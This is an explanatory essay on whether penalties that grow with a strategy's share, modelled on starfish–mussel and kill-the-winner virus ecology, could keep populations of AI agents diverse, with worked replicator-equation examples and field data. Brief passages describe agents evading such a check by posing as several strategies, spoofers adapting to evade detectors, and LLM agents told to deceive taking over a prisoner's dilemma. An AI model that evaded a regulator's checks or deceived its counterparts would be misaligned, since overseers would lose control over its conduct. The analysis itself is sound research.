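# Can density-dependent checks keep populations of AI agents from collapsing to one strategy?

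## What it means for one strategy to take over, and what a check on dominance does

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or a firm, such as by negotiating with a supplier, setting hotel room prices or watching a network for intruders. A strategy is the rule an agent follows to decide what to do in each situation, and agents that follow the same rule count as one strategy, whoever owns them. When owners copy whichever strategy earns most, the population can collapse to one strategy, meaning that strategy's share of the population, written x, reaches 1 or comes so close that the others no longer affect outcomes.

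Some ecosystems avoid takeover by a single competitor because the leading competitor's enemies harm it more as it spreads. Predatory starfish do this to mussels on some shores, and under the kill-the-winner hypothesis, viruses do it to fast-growing microbes. A density-dependent check is any penalty, attack or limit that restrains a strategy more as it becomes more common. Could such a check keep several strategies in use among interacting AI agents?

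Suppose a thousand manufacturers each let an agent negotiate the purchase of parts. At first the agents bargain in a dozen ways. One way, such as opening very low and conceding late, saves firms slightly more than the rest, and other firms hear about it. After a few years of switching, almost every agent bargains that way. Nobody planned this, and each switch made sense for the firm that made it. Hotels could converge on one pricing rule in the same way, and banks on one defence against fraud.

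Some evidence points to a pull towards a single strategy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of procurement bargaining between large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind most current agents), found that a model's capability governs how much of the gains from trade its agents realise. That gives every buyer a reason to move to the same strong model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put twenty agents into a market that charged them for each piece of text they produced. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced with altered copies of the most profitable ones. In eight of ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

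Agents that all use the same strategy share its weaknesses. An attacker who finds the one opening that makes the popular bargaining strategy overpay can use it on nearly every buyer, and the gain from finding it grows in proportion to the number of targets. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar argument about software, that if one model writes, defends and tests the code, a flaw that gets past it at one stage will probably get past it at the other two.

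Agents' ordinary mistakes are also correlated. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had agents bet on the answers to quiz questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had a pairwise correlation, ρ, of about 0.70. By the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, also about 1.4. Drawing agents from different model families raised the figure only to about 2.2. The main model in these tests was small and dates from 2024, so the exact numbers may not hold for current systems.

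Buying models from different suppliers therefore does little to guarantee variety. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Because a count of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes, diversity needs to be measured by behaviour.

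Uniformity can also be useful. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews work on its harms and benefits. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule that looks best to each user can lower overall welfare when everyone uses it. Peng and Garg found in 2024 that shared evaluation in matching markets can help applicants find viable matches, while making outcomes more variable for high-risk applicants. And if one strategy is the best, a population loses some performance by keeping others.

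### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists call the tendency of the best competitor to end up alone competitive exclusion. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". Hardin argued that if two populations do not interbreed, live in the same territory and make their living in exactly the same way, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin added that no two rates in the real world are ever precisely equal, so one population always multiplies faster.

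Hardin imagined a savings bank with two depositors to show that a smaller advantage delays a takeover but doesn't prevent it. The bank pays one depositor 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to their holdings. Eventually the second depositor has all the money. If they start with equal deposits and interest is added yearly, the favoured depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent of the total. At 3 percent against 2, it would take about 470 years.

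Laboratory populations have behaved this way. Hardin reports that Thomas Park and collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but which one varied, even when the experimenters kept conditions as constant as they could.

The principle is less secure than the beetle example suggests. Hardin himself argued that observation cannot refute it, because when two species persist together, an ecologist can always suppose some unnoticed difference between them. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources, and showed that earlier proofs of exclusion all relied on the very restrictive assumption that growth rates are linear functions. In nature, many kinds of plankton share a handful of nutrients. It is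 safer to read the principle as predicting exclusion between near-identical competitors in steady conditions, and to treat coexistence, where it occurs, as needing an explanation.

Hardin also applied the reasoning to firms. Unrestricted competition ends in monopoly, and societies pass antitrust laws to prevent this. A check on dominant strategies among AI agents would have the same purpose.

### Numbers, shares and growth when rare

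A check can respond to a strategy's density, which is the number of agents using it, or to its share, which is the fraction of agents using it. If 700 agents out of 1,000 use strategy A, its density is 700 and its share is 70 percent. If the population doubles with the same mix, the density rises to 1,400 but the share stays at 70 percent. Someone deciding whether to develop an exploit looks at density because it gives the number of victims, while a regulator that fines any strategy used by more than half the market looks at share.

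Density dependence means that growth or payoff changes with absolute numbers, while frequency dependence means that it changes with share. Under negative frequency dependence, a strategy's payoff falls as its share rises, so rare strategies gain ground and variety is preserved. Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, explain that any system with limited resources shows density dependence, but that this produces negative frequency dependence only if each species limits itself more than it limits the others. Hardin's bank is density-dependent but lacks negative frequency dependence. It imposes a levy when the total grows too large, but takes the same fraction from both depositors, which does nothing for the one who is losing. In a population of fixed size, numbers and shares change together, so the distinction disappears.

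A simple test of coexistence is to let one competitor settle in alone, add a few of the other, and see whether the newcomers increase, then repeat with the roles swapped. If each increases when rare, both can persist, though chance can still eliminate a very small population. If one shrinks when rare, it will disappear from the community.

Whether one competitor takes over depends on how far apart the two are in fitness and how much more each one limits its own kind than the other. Adler and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two annual plants. Suppose each plant suppresses the other species only 55 percent as much as its own. With fecundities of 8.1 and 11.9, their formula gives the weaker species a growth rate of about 1.16 times a year when rare, so both species persist. If the fecundities are instead 7.2 and 12.8, the rate drops to about 0.96, and the weaker species dies out because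 the same self-limitation can't offset the larger fitness gap.

### Replicator dynamics

For strategies, the standard way to work this out is the replicator equation. Write xᵢ for the share of strategy i, fᵢ for what it earns at the current mix, and m for the average payoff across the population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − m), where m = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, at a speed proportional to the difference. The equation includes the factor xᵢ because strategies spread by being copied, so a strategy that nobody uses cannot spread.

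The replicator equation is useful even if agents don't reproduce, as long as their owners imitate each other. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each compared earnings with a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's set-up if it had earned more. Under their rule, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a user earning 0.8 who meets one earning 1.0 switches with a probability of about 55 percent, while the higher earner switches the other way with a probability of about 45 percent. So imitation can be quite unreliable and still push the shares in the direction that the replicator equation gives. The simulated users also occasionally changed their set-up at random, which kept any option from vanishing for good, so collapse has to include shares close to 1.

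Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, applied the equation to language-model agents that wrote programs to play against one another. Some agents were told to cooperate, some to deceive where it helped, and some to maximise their payoff. In a game of collecting coins, the payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. That game had two stable states, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents, and the starting mix determined which one the population reached.

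### A worked example

Take a population of fixed size with two strategies. Strategy A earns a = 1.0 and strategy B earns b = 0.8. With A's share written x, the replicator equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(A's payoff − B's payoff).

With no check, the last bracket is always 0.2, so A's share grows whatever the current mix of strategies. It rises from 1 percent to 99 percent in about 46 units of time.

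Now let each strategy pay a penalty of k times its own share. A nets a − kx, and B, whose share is 1 − x, nets b − k(1 − x). The shares stop moving when the two are equal:

a − kx = b − k(1 − x)

2kx = k + (a − b)

x = 1/2 + (a − b)/(2k)

Both strategies survive only if this x is below 1, which requires k to be greater than a − b, here 0.2. Testing whether each strategy grows when rare gives the same threshold. When nearly everyone uses A, its users lose almost all of k and are left with about a − k, while the first few users of B lose almost nothing and are left with about b. B therefore grows only if b is larger than a − k. A grows when rare at any k, because a is larger than b.

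With k = 0.5, A settles at 70 percent. The penalty is 0.35 for A's users and 0.15 for B's, so both net 0.65. This mix is stable because if A rises to 90 percent, it nets 0.55 against B's 0.75 and falls back, and if it drops to 50 percent, it nets 0.75 against 0.55 and recovers. With k = 0.1, the formula gives A an impossible share of 1.5. Even when every agent uses A, it nets 0.9, which is more than B can ever earn, so the weaker check slows A's takeover but B still disappears.

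| Penalty strength k | A's final share | Average payoff before penalties | Average payoff after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Strategic diversity here means the number of strategies that survive and how evenly the population divides between them. It lowers the average payoff. At k = 0.5 the average before penalties is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, compared with 1.0 if every agent used A, because three agents in ten use the worse strategy. Stronger penalties make the split more even and the loss larger, up to a limit of 0.1 at an equal split.

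The total loss is 0.06 if the penalty is a fee that the enforcer (whatever applies the check) returns to the population in equal shares. An attack destroys what it takes, so the loss rises to 0.35 and the agents are left with 0.65. The example leaves out a benefit of the check, which is that an exploit against A no longer hits everyone. The check is worth having only if the losses this avoids exceed the loss the check causes.

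A flat penalty doesn't help B. If every agent loses 0.5 whatever its strategy, A nets 0.5 and B nets 0.3. The average payoff also falls by 0.5, so the differences in the replicator equation stay the same and B vanishes just as fast. A tax of half of every payoff shrinks the gap to 0.1 and makes the takeover last twice as long, but A still wins. Raising the cost of taking part, for example with a licence fee, does not check dominance unless the cost rises with a strategy's share.

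### What the cases have to establish

The example assumes that B would vanish if nothing protected it. In a real population, that assumption needs evidence, and a large leading share is not enough, because chance alone can produce one. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead of by bankruptcy, the most successful founder's descendants still made up 32 percent of the final population on average. Selection in the market that charged for text raised that share to 93 percent. The difference between the two figures is the evidence for collapse through competition.

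Showing that a check works also requires a comparison, because two strategies that coexist under a penalty might have coexisted without it. Convincing evidence would be that the leading strategy spreads when the check is removed, or that a rare strategy gains ground when the check is applied. The penalty must also be strong enough, since one below the threshold doesn't change the final outcome. The enforcer has to tell A from B and estimate their shares before it can penalize them differently. The drawbacks of the check then include the resources needed to run the enforcer, as well as the worse strategies that the check keeps in use.

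Agents may also adapt to the check. If the users of A could split, passing as three separate strategies of equal size, each part would bear only a third of the penalty. At k = 0.5, A would then net 0.83 even if everyone used it, enough to drive out B. But evasion can make a strategy less effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a financial market. Spoofers could adapt to evade successive improved detectors, but their spoofing became less effective as they did. A check can still work against that kind of evasion. In the worked example, users of A who escaped the whole penalty but gave up more than 0.2 to do so would still lose ground to a rare B.

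## Starfish and mussels: a predator that keeps the best competitor in check

Removing a check is the most direct way to find out whether it holds back a leading competitor. Robert Paine, an ecologist at the University of Washington, began removing starfish from a rocky shore in 1963. Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, proposed that the diversity of a place depends on how well predators prevent one species from monopolising the resource that limits the rest. Between the tide lines, that resource is usually space on the rock, where seaweeds and attached animals hold on. An ecologist can see directly which species occupies that space.

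### The experiment at Mukkaw Bay

At Mukkaw Bay, on the coast of Washington State, the ochre star (*Pisaster ochraceus*) eats barnacles, mussels and chitons, which are flat grazing molluscs with armoured backs. From June 1963, Paine kept a stretch of shore about 8 metres long, spanning 2 metres of height, clear of these starfish by removing them with a crowbar. He left the shore next to it alone as a control.

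The control did not visibly change. California mussels (*Mytilus californianus*) and barnacles formed a band across the middle of the shore, and a more varied community of seaweeds, limpets, chitons, anemones and a sponge lived below it. In the cleared stretch, acorn barnacles settled first and occupied 60 to 80 percent of the space by September. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the seaweeds had gone or were disappearing, and the chitons and larger limpets had left for lack of room and food. The number of species had fallen from 15 to 8, and Paine expected mussels to dominate the area eventually.

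Some species that starfish do not eat also suffered. The sponge and the sea slug that grazes on it disappeared, and anemones became sparser. Starfish had helped these species only indirectly, by keeping rock open.

Whelks, which are predatory snails, became 10 to 20 times as dense in the stretch cleared of starfish. Paine thought they had slowed the mussels' spread, but he saw no effect on diversity. A whelk penetrates one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell attached to the rock, whereas a starfish can remove 20 to 60 barnacles at once. To preserve diversity, a predator had to free space on the rock as well as kill the animals occupying it.

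Paine's experiment was small, with one cleared stretch, one control and about a year of results, and he acknowledged that the community had not reached equilibrium. He also compared food webs on three coasts, counting 45 species in the Gulf of California, 11 at Mukkaw Bay and 8 in Costa Rica, where no starfish played this role. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the coasts differ in many ways besides their starfish and the Costa Rican figures come from five days of observation. Later removal experiments are more persuasive. Moritsch and Raimondi (2018), in *Reduction and recovery of keystone predation pressure after disease-related mass mortality*, report that experiments at many places on the Pacific coast have had the same result, with mussels spreading when starfish stay scarce for long enough.

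Paine introduced the word "keystone" in a follow-up article in 1969. A keystone predator is one whose effect on a community is large relative to its abundance.

### Why the predator has to hit the best competitor hardest

A predator that eats several kinds of prey preserves diversity only if it harms the best competitor most. The ecologists Ehrlich and Gaedke describe this as a trade-off between competitiveness and defence, in which a species that is good at taking space or food must be worse at avoiding predators.

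A predator or grazer speeds up the loss of species when it prefers the weaker competitors. Lubchenco (1978), in *Plant species diversity in a marine intertidal community*, found that a single species of snail in New England could either raise or lower diversity. In tide pools, the snail's favourite seaweed is also the best competitor, and diversity was highest at intermediate numbers of snails. At higher numbers, grazing removed most species. On rock exposed at low tide, the snail's favourite seaweeds are the weaker competitors, and grazing reduced diversity.

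The two strategies from the earlier worked example can show what the trade-off requires. A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.8. Replace the penalty on each strategy's share with a single predator that attacks both at intensity P. If A's vulnerability is v and B's is w, A nets 1.0 − vP and B nets 0.8 − wP. They are equal when

1.0 − vP = 0.8 − wP

P = 0.2/(v − w)

If A and B are equally vulnerable, no such P exists, because the predator harms both equally and A still wins. If B is more vulnerable, the predator widens A's lead.

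Let v = 1 and w = 0.5, so that A is twice as vulnerable as B and the break-even intensity is 0.4. At a constant intensity of 0.3, A nets 0.70 against B's 0.65 and takes over. At a constant 0.5, B nets 0.55 against A's 0.50 and takes over. An attack of constant intensity therefore only changes which strategy wins. For both to persist, the attack has to intensify as A spreads. If P equals 0.6 times A's share, for example, A settles at two thirds of the population and both strategies net 0.6.

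Predators can provide this feedback by multiplying when the vulnerable prey is plentiful, or by choosing to eat it more often. Paine compared a shore with starfish to a shore without them, so his experiment does not show whether the risk to each mussel rose as mussels became more common. Mussels also have a refuge high on the rock, where they survive even if starfish are numerous below, because starfish tolerate exposure to air poorly.

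A single shared predator also cannot, in general, keep three strategies in balance, because adjusting the intensity of its attack can usually equalise only two payoffs. Suppose a third strategy, C, earns 0.9. At the balance between A and B, where P is 0.4 and both net 0.6, C nets the same only if its vulnerability is exactly 0.75. If its vulnerability is 0.8, C nets 0.58 and dies out. If it is 0.7, C nets 0.62 and spreads, and the mix cannot settle until one of the three dies out.

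An enforcer that tracks each strategy separately can keep more strategies in the population. The penalty in the earlier example subtracts 0.5 times each strategy's share from its payoff. Under it, A, C and B settle at about 53, 33 and 13 percent, each with a net payoff of 0.73. A fourth or fifth strategy could join them if the penalty were strong enough. Viruses that each attack one kind of microbe are closer to such an enforcer than starfish are.

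Field studies suggest that a keystone predator can keep many prey species together, but in models the trade-off alone allows only two to coexist (Kuang and Chesson, 2009, *Re-visiting the keystone predator concept*). The coexistence of the 15 species at Mukkaw Bay probably also depended on other factors, such as differences in the height at which each grows best, or waves that tear open patches in the mussel bed.

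### Counting species on the rock or in the mussel bed

Paine counted mainly the species that live on the rock itself, and noted that he had no data on the small animals among the threads that anchor mussels. *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) shows how much this omission matters. Mussels take space from other species on the rock, but their shells add new surface, and worms, snails and crustaceans live in the gaps between them. From 1974 to 1976, Suchanek took 54 samples of mussel bed, totalling 5.4 square metres, at four sites in Washington State. The samples contained more than 389,000 organisms. Including a few species seen outside the formal counts, the list came to 304 species.

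| What is counted | Starfish present, rock mostly free of mussels | Starfish nearly absent, thick mussel bed |
|---|---|---|
| Species holding space on the rock | 15 to 18 | about 8 |
| All species in the community | about 45 | more than 300 |

Removing starfish therefore roughly halves one measure of diversity and raises the other more than sixfold. Ecologists have often overlooked this difference. Lafferty and Suchanek found that most papers citing Paine cite him for the general claim that predators increase diversity, and that only 1 percent specify which species he counted.

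The larger figure compares what lives in a patch of mussel bed with what lives in a patch of open rock. Paine's control area kept its band of mussels above the more varied zone, so a shore with starfish can contain both communities. The gain from losing starfish would therefore probably be much smaller across a whole shore than the table suggests.

A dominant strategy among AI agents could have the same double effect. If thousands of firms build tools around one popular negotiating agent, a penalty on that agent might increase the number of bargaining strategies in use but reduce the variety of tools. A count of strategies corresponds to Paine's count of the species holding the rock and would not include the tools, which have to be measured separately.

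### What happened when disease killed the starfish

Starting in 2013, a wasting disease killed ochre stars along most of the Pacific coast of North America, removing the predator as Paine's experiment had, but on a far larger scale. In Oregon, the density of ochre stars had fallen by 59 to 84 percent by September 2014, according to *Sea Star Wasting Disease in the Keystone Predator Pisaster ochraceus in Oregon* (Menge, Cerny-Chipman and colleagues, 2016).

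Attacks on mussels fell even further. For *Predation rates by Pisaster ochraceus on Mytilus californianus* (2026), Menge and Gravem set out clumps of 30 to 50 mussels just below the natural beds every year, fenced starfish out of half the plots and compared the losses. At the seven sites, predation dropped to nearly zero and stayed there for three to eight years. At two of them, it had still not recovered in 2024. If starfish had been holding the mussels back everywhere, the beds should have spread down the shore and displaced the species below.

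Mussels did not spread far on most shores. Gravem, Elahi and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanisms driving resistance and resilience to community change*, compared 14 sites from central Oregon to central California two to three years after the outbreak and found that mussels had taken over in some places but not others. The final report of a coast-wide project, published by the ocean data repository BCO-DMO, concluded that mussels only rarely became abundant on the low shore and that their vertical range changed little at most sites.

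Gravem's *Mussel Bed Dynamics* reports a similar result from 1,297 photographed plots at five Oregon sites from 2015 to 2020. Mussel cover did not increase within the beds, and the beds' limits did not shift detectably. The survey could have missed some changes because work at two of the sites began only in 2017. At another site the lower limit dropped by 0.54 metres, but the measurements varied too much for this to be statistically significant.

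Farther south, mussel beds did expand. Moritsch (2021), in *Expansion of intertidal mussel beds following disease-driven reduction of a keystone predator*, measured beds on vertical rock walls at six sites in central California. Over four years, the upper edge stayed in place while the lower edge moved down the rock by an average of 18.7 centimetres, with wide variation, and the community below survived in a narrower strip.

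*Keystone interdependence* (Smith, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) compared four sites around the Monterey Peninsula before and after the outbreak. Mussels covered 5.4 percent of the surveyed area in 2009 to 2012 and 18.4 percent in 2013 to 2021. Their average length also rose from about 38 to 48 millimetres. The increase began after a lag of about three years, so a survey that ended in 2015 would have missed it.

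Gerraty, Cox‐Ammann and colleagues (2026), in *Marine heatwave and keystone predator loss drive broad‐scale decline and hinder recovery*, found a smaller average change across 13 sites in Oregon and California. Mussel cover rose by 7.5 percentage points, and the lower part of the mussels' range moved down by 0.13 metres. Paine's experiment predicts a change in this direction, but the stretch he cleared covered 2 metres of height, so a shift of 0.13 metres still leaves most of the low shore to other species.

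#### Why mussels expanded on some shores only

Adult mussels stay attached to the rock, so a bed moves down the shore mainly when young mussels settle below it and grow. In many places, few young mussels arrived. The BCO-DMO report describes a collapse in their settlement during the heatwave and strong El Niño of 2014 to 2017. Gravem notes unusually low settlement at several of the unchanged Oregon sites, whereas sites near Cape Blanco, farther south in Oregon, had high settlement and drastic changes in their mussel beds. In central California, Moritsch found that beds expanded more where more young mussels settled. The number of starfish at a site before the disease did not predict how far its beds expanded. These are correlations, but they appear in separate surveys and are what we would expect from how mussel beds grow.

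The heatwave also makes it harder to attribute the mussels' expansion to the loss of starfish. Gerraty and colleagues photographed sea palms, a kelp that grows among mussels, at five sites. Between 2012–2013 and the years after the heatwave, the kelp's cover fell from 81 to 9 percent of its maximum, while mussel cover rose from 28 to 88 percent of its maximum. Warm water had probably killed much of the kelp directly, leaving mussels more open rock to colonise. The disease and the heatwave came so close together that a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

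Starfish recovery is a less convincing explanation for the lack of change. The Ecological Society of America (2025) summarized Oregon surveys in which juvenile starfish increased by more than 8,000 percent in 2015. Total numbers later recovered at many sites, but average body size recovered at only a few. Moritsch and Raimondi point out that small starfish eat fewer mussels and cannot eat the largest ones. Menge and Gravem measured almost no predation for at least three years. Recovery could still have stopped a slow mussel expansion where predation returned soonest, but it cannot explain much where predation stayed low for eight years.

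Other predators compensated for the loss of starfish in at least one place. On a shore in northern California, Hull and Bourdeau (2017), in *Can crabs kill like a keystone predator?*, removed starfish and found that mussels outside cages died at 43 to 294 times the rate of mussels inside them. Large crabs were responsible at low levels on the shore. The coast-wide project tested gulls, crabs, whelks and a smaller starfish and found little or no sign that they had kept mussels from taking over elsewhere. Around Monterey, sea otters increased the share of their foraging effort devoted to mussels from about 7 to 18 percent as mussels became more plentiful. A density-dependent check needs this kind of feedback, but the mussels still expanded.

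Starfish limited mussels only where enough young mussels arrived to extend the bed. Where few arrived, losing the starfish changed little, even if the same starfish would have mattered in a year of heavy settlement. A check on AI agents could be similarly hard to judge. Suppose a regulator lifts a penalty on the most popular bargaining strategy and the strategy's share stays the same. The penalty may have been useless, or long contracts may have kept firms from switching during the trial. To find out which, the regulator would need to know how many firms were free to switch, and to run the trial long enough for them to switch.

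## Viruses and bacteria: the kill-the-winner model and its tests

A single shared predator can usually balance only two competitors, yet seawater holds many kinds of bacteria that live on the same few nutrients. Viruses that infect bacteria, called bacteriophages or phages, may help explain how these bacteria coexist. A phage enters a cell, copies itself and bursts the cell, releasing the copies. Marine phages generally infect a narrow range of hosts, so each kind of bacterium can have its own phage, which multiplies when that host becomes common.

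In *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate, abundance, diversity*, Thingstad and Lignell (1997) modeled bacteria with two kinds of enemy. Protists, single-celled grazers, eat bacteria of every kind and set their total number. Viruses control how many kinds make up that total. In *Elements of a theory for the mechanisms controlling abundance, diversity*, Thingstad (2000) described viruses that "kill the winner" and so let competing species coexist. "Kill" here means holding a population down, not wiping it out. The theory reproduced two observations from natural waters: viruses outnumber bacteria about ten to one, and they cause 10 to 50 percent of bacterial losses. These figures are weak evidence about diversity, because viruses that attacked every kind equally could also produce them.

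### Why faster growth feeds the virus

Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, left out the grazers and paired each strain of bacteria with one virus. Write Bᵢ for the density of strain i and Vᵢ for the density of its virus:

dBᵢ/dt = bᵢBᵢ − eBᵢ(B₁ + B₂ + …) − pBᵢVᵢ

dVᵢ/dt = βpBᵢVᵢ − dVᵢ

The strain grows at its own rate bᵢ. Competition lowers that rate by e times the total bacterial density, and the strain's virus infects it at rate p. Each infected cell releases β new viruses, and viruses decay at rate d.

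At the steady state nothing changes, so both right-hand sides are zero. Dividing the second equation by Vᵢ leaves βpBᵢ = d, and therefore

Bᵢ = d/(βp)

The growth rate bᵢ does not appear in this formula. It appears in the density of the virus, which follows from the first equation:

Vᵢ = (bᵢ − e(B₁ + B₂ + …))/p

Xue and Goldenfeld used ten strains with growth rates from 0.75 to 1.2, and set p = 2, β = 10, d = 0.5 and e = 0.1. Every strain settles at the same bacterial density, 0.5/(10 × 2) = 0.025, regardless of its growth rate. The ten strains have a combined density of 0.25, so competition lowers each strain's growth rate by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Faster-growing strains support more viruses, with virus densities ranging from (0.75 − 0.025)/2 = 0.3625 for the slowest strain to 0.5875 for the fastest.

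In the earlier example with two strategies, a penalty of strength k saved the weaker one only if k exceeded the leader's advantage. These equations have no such threshold, because a virus keeps multiplying as long as its host stays above 0.025. If the fastest strain doubled its growth rate to 2.4, its virus would rise to 1.1875 and the strain would return to 0.025. A strain's abundance depends instead on how effective its virus is. A strain whose virus released 5 copies per cell instead of 10 would settle at 0.05.

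A strain that no virus can infect can come to dominate the population. Without viruses the fastest strain would reach a density of 1.2/0.1 = 12, so the ten strains, with a total density of 0.25, use very little of the available capacity. A resistant strain that grows at 0.7, more slowly than any of the ten, would spread until the total density reached 7 and would then make up 96 percent of the bacteria. The other ten would survive at 0.025 each, with fewer viruses.

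| Strain's growth rate | Density of the strain | Density of its virus | Density of its virus after the resistant strain spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.3625 | 0.025 |
| 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.4875 | 0.150 |
| 1.20 | 0.025 | 0.5875 | 0.250 |

Xue and Goldenfeld measure diversity by Shannon entropy, −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of strain i. It is 0 for a single strain and 2.30 for ten equal ones. The resistant strain cuts it to about 0.24, although no strain has died out. If the resistant strain grew at 0.97 instead of 0.7, the five slower strains would die out. Korytowski and Smith (2017), in *Permanence and Stability of a Kill the Winner Model in Marine Ecology*, also found, in a version with a grazer, that all the populations can persist only if the resistant strain grows slowest. The grazer fixes the total number of bacteria, and the resistant strain makes up whatever part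 of that total the other strains do not.

### Chance extinction and resupply by mutation

Korytowski and Smith also proved that, when their conditions hold, every population eventually stays above some minimum density, whatever the starting mix. But their equations treat density as a continuous quantity, so the minimum can be less than one cell. Real bacteria come in whole numbers, and a small population can die out by chance.

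Xue and Goldenfeld tested this by simulating individual births, infections and deaths with the same ten strains and the same rates. They set the system size to 1,000, so a density of 0.025 meant about 25 cells. Strains began to disappear at random, and the virus of each lost strain then died out for lack of hosts. All the bacteria were gone by about time 74, a worse outcome than a takeover by one strain.

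Xue and Goldenfeld then let bacteria and viruses mutate. A bacterial cell mutates into one of the two neighbouring strains at rate μ, and viruses mutate in the same way. They ran 100 simulations at each value of μ and found three regimes.

- At very low rates, the community dies out before mutants can rescue it.
- At intermediate rates, such as μ = 0.015, winners take turns. Most strains stay close to extinction until a mutant happens to appear when few of its viruses are around. It grows to dominate, its virus catches up and cuts it down, and another strain takes its place.
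- At high rates, such as μ = 1, all the strains stay near their steady-state densities, and diversity approaches its maximum.

The high-mutation regime reveals little about the effect of viruses, because at μ = 1 a cell changes strain about as often as it divides, and mutation that fast would spread a population over several strains even without viruses. The middle regime is more informative, since a cell there changes strain only about once in 65 divisions. Many strains take the lead over time in this regime, but a survey on any one day could find a single leading strain.

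Xue and Goldenfeld obtained the same three regimes when they let the number of strains vary and made mutants grow more slowly the more they differed from the original type. Their simulations do not include space. In the sea, currents can bring a lost strain back from neighbouring water, which would have the same effect as mutation. Xue and Goldenfeld suggest treating a well-mixed model as a description of one small volume of water.

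Populations of AI agents also need a way to resupply lost strategies. If a thousand firms divide evenly among ten bargaining strategies, each strategy has a hundred users, and some could lose all of them by chance. A penalty on the most common strategy makes a lost one profitable again, but under the replicator equation a strategy with no users cannot spread, so somebody has to reinvent it or keep a copy.

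### Epidemics that strike the largest strain

In *Population cycles and species diversity in dynamic Kill-the-Winner model of microbial ecosystems*, Maslov and Sneppen (2017) replaced steady predation with rare, severe epidemics. In their model, the total population stays fixed while faster-growing strains gain on slower ones. At random intervals, one strain collapses to a small fraction γ of its size. Each strain's chance of being the one that collapses equals its share of the population.

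In one run with eight strains, each collapse left one cell in a thousand. After about 100 collapses three strains remained, and they were the three fastest. The slow strains vanished because collapses, unlike the viruses in the steady-state equations, offset only a limited range of growth rates. The number of survivors is roughly

D = |ln γ|/(σΔt)

where σ is the spread of growth rates and Δt the average time between collapses. Halving the time between epidemics doubles the number of surviving strains. So does making each epidemic leave one cell in a million instead of one in a thousand. Maslov and Sneppen call it counterintuitive that more violent disturbance should produce more diversity.

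Averaging the losses over time makes the result less surprising. A strain with share x collapses at a rate of x/Δt, and each collapse removes |ln γ| of its accumulated growth. On average, this reduces its growth rate by kx, where k = |ln γ|/Δt, which is the same penalty as in the earlier worked example. If two strategies earn 1.0 and 0.8, and an epidemic that leaves one in a thousand survivors strikes every 14 units of time, k is about 0.5 and the better strategy averages about 70 percent of the population, as it did before.

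The average is misleading, though, because with only two strains and thousandfold collapses, one strain makes up nearly the whole population at most moments. This mechanism would also suit AI agents poorly. Diversity is supposed to limit the damage from a successful exploit against the most popular strategy, but in this model it is maintained by such exploits.

Steady diversity in this model depends on large strains being more likely to collapse. In earlier simulations, Maslov and Sneppen made the chance of collapse the same for all population sizes, or higher for small ones, and diversity rose and fell in waves.

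An enforcer that attacks whichever competitor is largest does not need a specialist for each one. *Immune surveillance and microbial escape in the aging host* (2026) models an immune system that acts when the total number of microbes is high, and then suppresses any species whose share has passed a threshold. In the model, diversity stayed high with this rule, but one or two species took over without it. A regulator could apply a similar rule using only reliable figures on each competitor's share, whereas a virus, or an exploiter trained to beat one particular agent, has to fit its target.

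### Viruses with more than one host

The steady-state model assumes that each virus infects one strain. Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022) dropped that assumption in *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems*. They began with one bacterial strain and repeatedly tried to add a random phage or bacterium, letting the populations settle each time. A new phage always infected the strain that had no phage, if there was one, and had a probability of infecting each other strain, which they varied between runs.

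Specialists still emerged in about 90 percent of the stable communities. The strongest infections formed pairs in which the phage fed mainly on one host and that host suffered mainly from that phage. Phages compete for hosts just as bacteria compete for food, so two phages that rely on the same host tend to exclude each other. This one-to-one structure can therefore arise without anyone designing it.

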